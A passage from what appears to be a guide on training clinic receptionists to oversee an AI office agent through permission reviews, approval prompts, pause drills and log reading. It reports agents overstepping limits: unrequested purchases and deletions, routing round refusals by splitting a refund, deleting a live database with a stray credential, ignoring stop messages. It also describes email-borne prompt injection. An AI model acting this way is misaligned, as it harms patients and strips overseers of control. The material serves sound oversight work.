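| A diagram of the agent, the software around it and the systems it acts on, with worked examples such as what the pause button can't undo | Kieras and Bovair found that a simple diagram improved performance, but that most people still mishandled one malfunction they had practised |
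| A dated list of what this agent can read, change, send and spend | Staff can't judge whether an action was more than a task needed without knowing what the agent is able to do, and the list changes whenever someone changes the settings |
| Which lines on the screen come from the software and which from the model | The agent's own account of a run can be incomplete or false |
| The seven failures in the table above, each with a local example | They are serious or easy to miss, and reception staff can recognise them |
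| One specific check for each common job, such as comparing the recipient's address with the patient's record, or confirming that one correct charge remains after a refund | Dissanayake and colleagues found that people often checked without testing for anything in particular |
| The clinic's unwritten rules, such as which calendar entries are hard to replace | Experienced staff know them, but newer colleagues may not, and the agent knows only what someone has told it |
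| Which decisions belong to reception, whom to call about the rest, and when to pause the agent | Someone who spots a fault and doesn't know what they are allowed to do about it may let it pass |

The clinic can leave out several subjects that a general AI course might include:

| Left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| How engineers build and train language models | It would not help staff predict the agent's next action, and a better score on AI concepts is no guarantee of better fault-spotting |
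| Programming | Python skill helped people check Python, and the agent's work at the clinic is appointments, refunds and emails |
| Writing instructions for the agent | Incoming messages start the routine runs, and someone else controls the standing instructions |
| Fairness and bias in AI | This agent mostly carries out patients' requests, but the subject should go back in if the clinic lets it decide who gets the earliest appointments |
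| Runs that go on too long or cost too much | A limit in the software deals with them more reliably than a person can |
| Flattery and excessive apology | Staff will notice these without training, and they do little harm in a confirmation email |

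## Teaching staff to judge permissions

The second item on the clinic's syllabus is a dated list of what the agent can read, change, send and spend. Staff also need a way to judge that list, because most people judge permissions poorly without help, often accepting them unread and keeping ones that nobody uses. A procedure that turns technical entries into plain questions could help, although nobody appears to have tested one on staff who oversee agents.

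### A procedure for reviewing permissions

Two receptionists and the practice manager could carry out the review together before the clinic starts using the agent, and again whenever someone changes its settings. The receptionists know what the daily jobs require, and the manager can get the settings changed. The review has five steps:

1. List everything the agent can reach. The supplier should provide this, including any logins or passwords stored where the agent could find them.
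2. Restate each entry as something that could happen. Yan's experiment used four categories that work well here: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. An entry can belong to more than one.
3. Ask whether the agent's ordinary jobs need it. Someone should be able to name a job from a typical week that the agent could not finish without it. "It might be useful" is not enough.
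4. Look for entries that are riskier together than apart.
5. Remove what no job needs, limit what jobs need only in part, and escalate anything that nobody in the room understands.

Yan's four categories leave one gap for a clinic. In the experiment, correcting the time of a calendar event fell into none of them, so the agent did it without prompting people who had set rules by category. That is reasonable for someone's own diary, but a wrong time in a clinic's calendar can mean a missed appointment. The clinic should add a fifth category for changes to anything other people rely on.

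Suppose the supplier's list for the office agent has seven entries, and the last two are left over from installation. The review confirms the billing and calendar limits that the clinic had already chosen, and adds others:

| Entry on the supplier's list | What it lets the agent do | What the routine jobs need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox: read all folders | Read every message to the clinic, including staff sickness notes | New messages from patients | Limit to the patients' inbox |
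| Billing: read | Read any patient's charges and debts | The record of the patient who wrote in | Limit to that patient |
| Billing: refund up to £100 | Make any number of payments of up to £100 | An occasional small refund | Limit to £100 per patient per week |
| Calendar: full control | Move or delete any entry, including those that staff made | Moving appointments | Ask reception before deleting a staff entry, and allow one deletion per run |
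| Mail: send | Send anything to any address | One message to one patient | Limit to the address in that patient's record |
| Shared drive: read and write | Read, change or delete the clinic's letters and staff files | Nothing | Remove |
| "Service key 2" | Nobody at the clinic knows | Nobody at the clinic knows | Escalate to the supplier |

The fourth step is the hardest to do by reading down a list of permissions, because the risk comes from combining them. Reading billing records and sending email are both routine, but together they let the agent tell one patient about another's debts. Limiting each run to one patient prevents most such disclosures, but not when a couple share an email address. A receptionist is more likely than the supplier to know which patients share one.

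A less obvious combination is being able to read messages from outsiders and act on them. Michael and Roesner point out in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) that agents cannot fully separate instructions from data. Someone posing as a patient could therefore email instructions to send that patient's billing history to a new address, and the agent might follow them. The limit on addresses would block this only if the agent can't also edit the address in the patient's record.

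### What people do without training

Yan's experiment is the best available evidence on how people outside the software industry make these decisions. Yan recruited US adults online in August 2026 for a study that took them about 11 minutes on average. They supervised a personal assistant that sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly that the user was travelling, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

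Each of the 113 participants used one of three permission designs. The first group allowed or refused each action. For the second group, a language model reviewed the actions first, and participants judged only those it had not cleared. Before the day began, the third group chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four categories.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Approval prompts per person | Average time spent deciding |
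|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimated that the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people using standing rules than among people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 percentage points lower than in the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead under all three designs.

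The main problem was that most of the rules left the decision to a later approval prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. When prompted, they approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

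People in this group approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, against 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of that gap may exist because anyone who chose "never" saw no prompt, which left more permissive people answering the prompts. This can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% already includes everything that the "never" rules blocked. Yan's data do not show why people who had set rules approved more.

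Neither of the actions covered by the rule for private information was necessary, so choosing "never" would have stopped both without hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and then approved about 70% of the requests. Participants could not know in advance which actions the rule would cover. Before the task, they had also said what they thought the assistant should do in similar situations. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve that action, and in 24 of them the person did.

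Better filtering did not solve the problem either. The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the person and cleared only necessary ones, so seven of every ten prompts in that group were for actions the user had not asked for. People still approved 46.1% of these overreach actions. An extra action can look helpful, as with the call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed.

Participants reported similarly high control under all three designs, so a clinic can't use receptionists' reports of feeling in control to judge whether its permissions work.

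This was a simulation with untrained participants, so it provides a baseline and doesn't test what a course could achieve. The four categories were coarse, and Yan added 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Approving a request classed as overreach was also not necessarily a mistake, because someone supervising their own assistant may decide on the spot that a lounge pass is a good idea. A receptionist has less freedom to change their mind in this way, because the money and the records belong to other people.

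Clinic staff also have an advantage over Yan's participants because their agent does much the same jobs every day, so they can look at past runs before choosing a rule. If each run sends one email, "ask before sending" would produce 120 prompts a day, which would take half an hour at 15 seconds each. A trainer could show staff a week of sent messages and have them write narrower rules, such as allowing standard confirmations to the address on record, blocking other addresses, and asking only about attachments. Yan similarly suggests that software could preview the actions a rule would cover before the user commits to it.

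"Never" rules do sometimes block legitimate work. Across all 35 people in the experiment, they blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 necessary ones.

### How software practitioners decide

People who work with agents professionally seem to apply much the same tests as the five-step review. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 81.3% were more likely to grant access with clear limits. Several practitioners also considered whether they could undo the action. One interviewee relied on backups and usually preferred to delete files by hand.

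Fewer of them apply these tests every time. Just under half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower. The survey also relied on volunteers, including some recruited through online forums about AI agents, who may think about permissions more than most people.

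Nearly all the practitioners (98.1%) were more willing to grant access that only let the agent read, a rule of thumb that would be dangerous at the clinic. It often makes sense for a programmer, because reading a code file doesn't break anything, but the worst fault in patient A's run began when the agent read patient B's billing record. The practitioners do treat private data differently, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. A receptionist who learns only that reading is safer than writing would miss this exception, which covers nearly everything the agent reads at a clinic.

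Some interviewees had also seen agents overreach. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route went against the refusals. The clinic's agent did much the same when it split the £140 refund. So when the review group removes or limits a permission, it should ask how else the agent could get the same result.

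### What happens to long lists of permissions

Older research on phones suggests that many people overlook permissions described in technical terms. Before installing an app in 2012, Android users saw a list of everything it could access and could either accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants in each study paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed.

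Understanding was no better. When the survey asked each person what three permissions allowed, only 3% got all three right. The answer choices tested, for example, whether people knew that permission to read a calendar does not include permission to change it. The results are old, and installing an app at home is a more casual decision than giving an agent access to medical bills. They still support restating each entry as what it lets the agent do, since a receptionist can't judge "Calendar: full control" without knowing that it includes deleting the nurse's training from the calendar.

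A fifth of the laboratory group, however, could describe cancelling an installation because of an app's permissions. Felt and colleagues thought such people could protect others by mentioning permissions in their app reviews. Similarly, one careful receptionist who comments on the clinic's list can help colleagues who would never have read it.

The clinic's task is closer to an access review, in which managers go through their colleagues' access to data and systems and revoke any that is no longer needed. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) found through interviews that these reviews are difficult partly because permissions are numerous and technically complex, and because there are exceptional cases. To decide well, a reviewer had to know each person's job, their current access and the history of that access. The researchers then designed a new screen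 for the task and compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 people. The new screen made reviewing more efficient in five of seven scenarios, but improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another. The products are now old, but the result suggests that a clearer display mainly saves time.

More recent figures suggest that managers revoke far too few permissions. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what percentage of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. The paper contrasts this with an earlier case study of a real review, in which managers revoked 1.2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the specialists were estimating for organisations in general, but the gap is large.

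Baumer and colleagues offer a convincing reason for it. A manager who revokes a permission a colleague needs gets an immediate complaint and takes the blame alone, but if the manager keeps an unnecessary one, usually nobody notices, and everyone who approved it before shares the responsibility. A clinic's staff have the same incentive, because a limit that stops a legitimate refund annoys a patient that day, while access to an unused shared drive annoys nobody. The third step of the review therefore asks for a reason to keep each permission, and any permission without one should be removed.

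People can do much better when they know what each job requires. Baumer and colleagues gave 102 students a one-page description of three teams in an imaginary marketing department, then asked them to review 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. The students took 22 minutes on average, and 21.6% of the permissions they kept were excessive. They also removed roughly nine of the 80 permissions that the teams needed. When every answer was preset to "reject", students removed more permissions but were not clearly more accurate.

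Every student received the page, so the experiment does not show how much it helped. Most of the students also had some background in business computing or IT security, and they did not face complaints from real colleagues. The result is still the most encouraging one for the clinic, whose receptionists already know what the agent's jobs require and whose list is much shorter than 160 entries.

### Settings and logins that allow more than they seem to

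The review depends on settings doing what their labels say, which they do not always do. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes went ahead without asking. For example, it created an email draft, and the technical record marked the request as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether.

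The other products had different problems. If a user gave a Claude Cowork session access to a folder, the session kept it, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it within this desktop app short of uninstalling it. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve every action that had a permission setting and didn't let them approve any in advance. These products change quickly and may already behave differently, and a clinic's supplier might not set them up the way they were tested.

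Staff can't discover such behaviour by reading the settings page, so whoever changes a setting should try a harmless action that the setting ought to block, such as asking the agent to email a test address that is not in any patient's record. If the message goes out, the limit does not work. The clinic should repeat the test after each update.

A login can also allow much more than the job it was made for. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with a login. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a credential that would allow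 this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

Crane had created that credential to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete live data. A single request deleted the data in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. When customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, a Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway, which hosted the database, recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery.

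Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the credential's broad access. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a credential could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower credentials existed and that this one had the widest access available, but concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Both sides have an interest in the answer, but they agree that the credential could do far more than the job required and that the deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since changed its system so that anyone can undo a deletion within 48 hours.

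PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, including one against unrequested destructive commands, but they did not stop the deletion. Crane quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke, though any agent's account of its own work is weak evidence of why it acted.

The PocketOS case is useful in training because it explains why the group starts its review by asking what each login can do, and not only what someone created it for. It also shows how little a receptionist could find out alone, since Crane runs a software company and still did not know what the credential allowed. For "Service key 2", the clinic's staff can only ask the supplier for a written answer, and have the key removed if none arrives.

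### Which errors training could fix

Training is most likely to help when staff can see everything they need for a decision but don't know what to look for. It can do little when the important facts are hidden or when the agent acts before anyone can respond. The errors described above divide roughly as follows:

| Error | Main remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treating reading as harmless | Training | Staff already know that patients' records are private, and need only apply this to the agent |
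| Choosing "ask" for everything | Training, using past runs | People can choose "never" or a narrower rule once they see which actions it would cover |
| Approving a helpful extra that nobody asked for | Training and narrower permissions | Staff can learn to compare the action with the request, but even people who saw every action let 40% of Yan's overreach through |
| Keeping a permission that no job needs | A rule that someone must justify keeping it | The incentive to leave things alone remains after a course |
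| Getting the same result by another route | Narrower permissions | The second route may not produce a prompt, as with the two smaller refunds |
| A setting that does not do what it says | Testing by the manager or supplier | The label gives staff no sign of the problem |
| A login that reaches beyond its job | Narrower permissions and a way to undo deletions | Its reach may be invisible even to a technical user |

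The evidence for the training rows is indirect, so a clinic should not assume a large gain, and even with one it would still need narrower permissions. Suppose 1% of the clinic agent's 1,200 daily actions are overreach, and trained staff see all 12 and catch 90% of them. About one would still get through each day, and some of those would be emails that nobody can unsend. Restricting the software to the address in the patient's record would prevent emails to any other address, however busy the reception desk is. The clinic should therefore review permissions before it designs the course, and spend the training time on decisions the software can't make.

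## Teaching staff to approve, refuse and stop actions

Once the clinic has narrowed the agent's permissions, the software blocks some actions, lets most others run and sends the rest to a person for approval. The receptionist who gets an approval prompt has to decide quickly, often with a patient at the desk. Untrained people do this badly. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach they saw, depending on the design. Staff also need to know how to stop an agent that has started doing something wrong, since the action may not have triggered a prompt.

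### Deciding on one action

A receptionist can work through five questions at each prompt:

1. What will change? Read the action itself (the entry, file or amount) and not just the agent's description of it.
2. Who does it affect? Look for anyone besides the patient who wrote in, including colleagues.
3. Can the clinic undo it? Staff can move an appointment back, but they can't recall an email.
4. Did the task ask for it? Compare the action with the patient's message.
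5. Is any answer still unclear? If so, refuse, and ask whoever is responsible for that area.

Here is how the questions might apply to two requests from the clinic's agent:

| Question | Delete the 10:20 entry "Hold, nurse training" | Email patient A with "letter.pdf" attached |
|---|---|---|
| What will change? | The training slot disappears | A file leaves the clinic |
| Who does it affect? | The nurse, and whoever arranged the training | Patient A, and anyone the letter is about |
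| Can the clinic undo it? | Yes, until someone else takes the slot | No |
| Did the task ask for it? | No, patient A asked for a Thursday appointment but not for this slot | Only if patient A asked for this letter |
| Decision | Refuse, and look for another time | Open the letter, and refuse if it is about someone else |

Reading the patient's message before the agent's explanation helps with the fourth question. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own decision before they see what the agent recommends, because people tend to agree with a recommendation they have already seen. Writing down every decision would take too long at a reception desk, but reading the message first takes little extra time.

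The best evidence on these questions comes from an experiment on what a prompt should display. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in ways the reviewer could not see from the request. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by finding out what went into the file.

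Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
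| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Reorganising the facts may have helped too, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and refused 14% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, receptionists who handled 60 prompts a day would have about eight wrongly refused requests to sort out.

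The experiment changed the prompt rather than training the volunteers, so it doesn't show that teaching the five questions would have the same effect. It does show a limit on what teaching can do, because a receptionist who knows to ask what is in "letter.pdf" can't find out if the prompt gives only the file name. Before training anyone, the clinic should ask its supplier for prompts that display the exact action, the patient's message and a way to open any attachment. Staff may also be less suspicious than the volunteers, because far fewer than half of the clinic's prompts will be for something wrong.

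### Five ways to intervene

"Stop the agent" can mean several different things, and each leaves something running:

| Act | What it halts | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | One tool call | The rest of the run, including another attempt by a different route |
| Pause | Further tool calls, in one run or in all of them depending on the product | Anything another program has already accepted, such as an email waiting to go out |
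| Take over | The agent's work on one job, if staff also pause that run | Every other run |
| Withdraw credentials | Actions that need that login | Actions through other logins, and sometimes a session that is already open |
| Escalate | Nothing | Everything, until the person who gets the call does something |

New staff are probably most likely to misunderstand refusal and escalation. The agent may try another route after a refusal, even though refusing an action feels final. It did this when the software refused the £140 refund. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, an automated check can block actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent is then supposed to find a safer approach, and that the software stops it and calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A clinic could set a stricter rule that a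 receptionist who refuses two actions in the same run pauses it and finishes the job by hand.

Staff should pause an agent before calling a manager, because an agent that is emailing the wrong patients will keep doing so while the receptionist waits for the practice manager to pick up the phone. Some agents also escalate on their own. Microsoft describes a setting that makes an agent contact a named person when it needs confirmation or more information. The clinic should also name a deputy for that person and make sure that the software treats an unanswered request as a refusal.

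Pausing has its own risks. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, includes the harm a wrong intervention could do among the factors that affect whether intervening is feasible. At the clinic, a pause could come after the agent has cancelled an appointment but before it has booked the new one. Whoever pauses a run should check the last completed action, then finish or reverse the job.

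A pause button also cannot protect against an action that takes effect immediately. As *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) points out, an agent can reach an outside target before the system has alerted a person, the person has decided what to do and the stop mechanism has worked. The software therefore has to hold such an action until someone approves it.

The manager should test refusals the same way as the agent's settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may record a rejection without blocking the action. The manager should therefore have the agent ask to delete a dummy calendar entry, then refuse the request and check whether the entry is still there.

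### A drill based on a deleted inbox

The opening case in Yan's paper makes a good drill because the person involved knew far more about AI than a receptionist would and still struggled to stop the agent. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. It then deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's main inbox.

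Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account along with a description of a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to delete more. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

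According to Yue, the main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long session to fit the amount of text the model can take in, and the original instruction was lost. This would explain why the agent began deleting without permission, but not why it ignored the later messages. She may have used the wrong words. 3DTested reports that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain word "stop". None of the four messages was that word alone. This is second-hand and may not be the reason, but someone in a hurry could easily type a sentence where the software requires a command.

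For the clinic's version, the supplier sets up a test copy of the system with 40 fictional patients whose doctor has fallen ill. The trainer has the agent email them new appointment times, all of them wrong, at a rate of one every five seconds. The receptionist starts at the front desk and has to:

1. Use the pause control, without typing to the agent or asking it to explain.
2. Watch the list of sent emails for 30 seconds to see whether the number is still rising.
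3. If it is, call the person who can withdraw the agent's email login.
4. Write down the time of the last email, and which patients received one.
5. Tell the practice manager, and leave the agent paused.

The trainer counts how many emails went out. Someone who spent three minutes sending messages to the agent, as Yue did, would stop it after 36 of the 40 emails had gone out. Staff should repeat the drill from every place they might be when something goes wrong, including at home if they can start the agent from there. The trainer may also find that nobody on the afternoon shift can withdraw the login, which the clinic would have to fix before using the agent.

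### Why noticing a problem is not enough

A receptionist who can stop the agent still has to recognise when to stop it. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four oversight strategies in a study with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely they involved the person.

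The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problem action than whether they corrected it. Agents took fewer problem actions under the plan-based strategies, but once a problem action was visible, the advantage of those strategies in helping people intervene successfully was not as large. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure. Their comments suggested that whether they intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it called for a decision.

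This is a reason for the clinic to put more effort into preventing bad actions than into having staff watch for them, and to make risky moments easy to recognise. Standing rules can help prevent bad actions in routine runs, as a plan does in unusual jobs. A prompt to delete a colleague's entry should look different from a routine notice, and staff should see examples of both in training.

Watching an agent closely also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. They could override the agent and then let it resume. Their supervision helped the agent avoid more of the manipulation, but their attention narrowed and they found the work mentally demanding. A receptionist checking whether the agent chose the right time may not notice that it has copied in another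 patient.

### Approval fatigue

People stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which build agents, both named it as a core vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurements. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. Most prompts were probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They may have looked at plans more carefully, or just had more reason to want changes.

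In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and receptionists would probably take more care with real patients' records. The fall from 17% to 5% may have causes other than fatigue, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. But about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when fatigue can explain little, and showing them fewer prompts would not have fixed that.

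Annoying prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Reception staff should not have either option, but they may press the manager to use one for them.

Reviewers also appear to change over months of ordinary work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient overall.

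Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation for the rise in approvals, but they did not measure the code's quality directly. If the agents improved, approving more of their work would be reasonable. A clinic will have the same difficulty interpreting its own approval rate, which could rise because the agent has improved or because staff have become less careful.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask whether more prompts could make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some capacity, *C*, and then gets worse with each further review. The chance of catching a dangerous action at review number *n* is:

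max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th on. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest. Sending even fewer let more dangerous actions through, because the software ran too many of them without asking.

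The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but nobody measured real reviewers. It assumes a capacity of 25, leaves out rest, and has fresh reviewers catch everything, which is much better than Anthropic's testers did. The clinic can use the idea that attention runs out, but should not adopt 25 as a limit.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies, including compulsory breaks, rotating people between tasks, and teaching them to notice when their attention is slipping. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less and less time on each decision while approving just as much. They warn that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A clinic that collects decision times should probably review them for the whole desk and use them to adjust the number of prompts before it questions any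 individual.

### How much to ask

Deciding whether to allow an action takes longer than reading a log entry, perhaps 20 seconds rather than 15. At that rate, approving all 1,200 of the agent's daily actions would take 6.7 hours, most of a receptionist's working day. If the software asks only about the 60 or so consequential actions, answering the prompts would take about 20 minutes. Those 60 might be 30 emails with attachments or unusual wording, 20 deletions of entries that staff made, and 10 refunds.

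Twenty seconds per prompt may be too little. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the fuller prompts typically took 33 to 39 seconds, and the group that took 16 seconds approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The clinic should allow 35 to 40 minutes a day for 60 prompts and share them among several people, such as three receptionists with 20 prompts each.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends sorting an agent's actions by their impact and how easily they can be undone into those it can take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. People will not always agree on where an action belongs. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45. Real colleagues may differ less, but the clinic's staff should agree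 on the categories together so that decisions don't depend on who is on duty.

Asking less means that 1,140 actions a day run without anyone seeing them first. Some will be wrong in ways that look routine, such as moving a patient to the wrong Thursday. Suppose, as before, that 12 of the day's 1,200 actions are overreach. If staff saw all 1,200 but caught only 5% of the overreach, like Anthropic's testers after many prompts, they would catch fewer than one a day. If the 60 prompts included six of the 12, and staff caught 17% of those, they would catch about one. On these figures, asking less is better as long as the prompts include at least four of the 12. But even with six included, about 11 would go uncaught, so the clinic can't rely on prompts alone, even well-chosen ones.

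An automated check could screen the other 1,140 actions, but it would miss some too. Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

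If the agent asks for approval less often, staff can still catch some of its mistakes by reviewing the actions in the "report" category. A list of every appointment the agent moved that day, with the patient's request beside each, would let a receptionist correct a wrong date before the patient turns up, without answering a prompt for every move.

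## Teaching staff to read an action log

A list of moved appointments shows a receptionist whether patients got the times they asked for, but someone has to read the action log to find out what else the agent did. Unlike a person answering an approval prompt, the reader has time to open other records and ask a colleague. But the actions have already happened, so the reader can only limit any damage and help prevent a repeat.

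### A reading procedure

New readers will probably start with the agent's closing message or with line 1 of the log. The closing message is a bad place to start because it gives the reader an account to confirm, and the first few lines usually record the agent looking things up. Staff can learn to work in this order instead:

1. Find the actions that changed something. These are the lines where the agent sent, moved, deleted, paid or submitted something, and a routine run has only a few.
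2. Compare them with the task. Reread the patient's message and ask whether it called for each action. Check whose records the agent opened too, since reading can also be overreach.
3. Check an independent record. Open the calendar, the sent mail or the billing system and see what is there now.
4. Look for assumptions and missing steps. Ask what the agent had to take for granted, and what an experienced colleague would have done that the log does not contain.
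5. Read the agent's summary last, and look for claims that nothing in the log or the other records supports.

Nobody appears to have tested this order as a whole, though research on people checking agents' work supports some of the steps.

A real log is harder to read than a tidy table. It might record a moved appointment as "event.update id=4417 start=10:40Z", where the Z means the time is in UTC, an hour behind British clocks in summer. The clinic's agent probably makes only about a dozen kinds of tool call, so the supplier could explain them all in a one-page glossary. A plain-English view would be better still, provided that ordinary software produces it from the log by fixed rules, because a language model could add its own mistakes.

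### A worked example

Suppose the clinic has narrowed the agent's permissions as planned. On Monday, patient C writes: "I can't make my blood test tomorrow. Could I have a morning next week instead? And how much do I still owe you?" The log of the run has 12 lines and two faults:

| Line | Request | Result from the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read new message from patient C | Message text |
| 2 | Search calendar for patient C, "blood test" | One entry: Tuesday 9:10, nurse |
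| 3 | Open "Appointment rules" on the shared drive | Refusal: no permission |
| 4 | Search calendar for free nurse appointments next week | Tuesday 15:00, Thursday 11:40 |
| 5 | Move patient C's blood test to Thursday 11:40 | Success |
| 6 | Read calendar entry for Thursday 11:40 | "Patient C, blood test" |
| 7 | Open patient C's billing record | Balance owed: £30 |
| 8 | Read email address in patient C's record | Address |
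| 9 | Save draft email to patient C | Success |
| 10 | Send draft | Accepted for sending |
| 11 | Search sent mail for patient C | One message, today |
| 12 | Mark patient C's message as dealt with | Success |

The agent's closing message reads: "Blood test moved to next Thursday at 11:40. Patient informed of the new time and the £30 balance. No further action needed."

Lines 5, 10 and 12 are the ones to read first, because they record the agent moving an appointment, sending an email and taking the message off the list of those awaiting a reply. All three actions fit patient C's request, and the agent opened nobody else's records.

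The receptionist then opens patient C's page in the calendar. It shows the blood test, but also an appointment with the doctor this Friday, six days before the test, to discuss the results. The agent had searched only for "blood test", so it never found or moved the doctor's appointment, and the appointment doesn't appear in the log.

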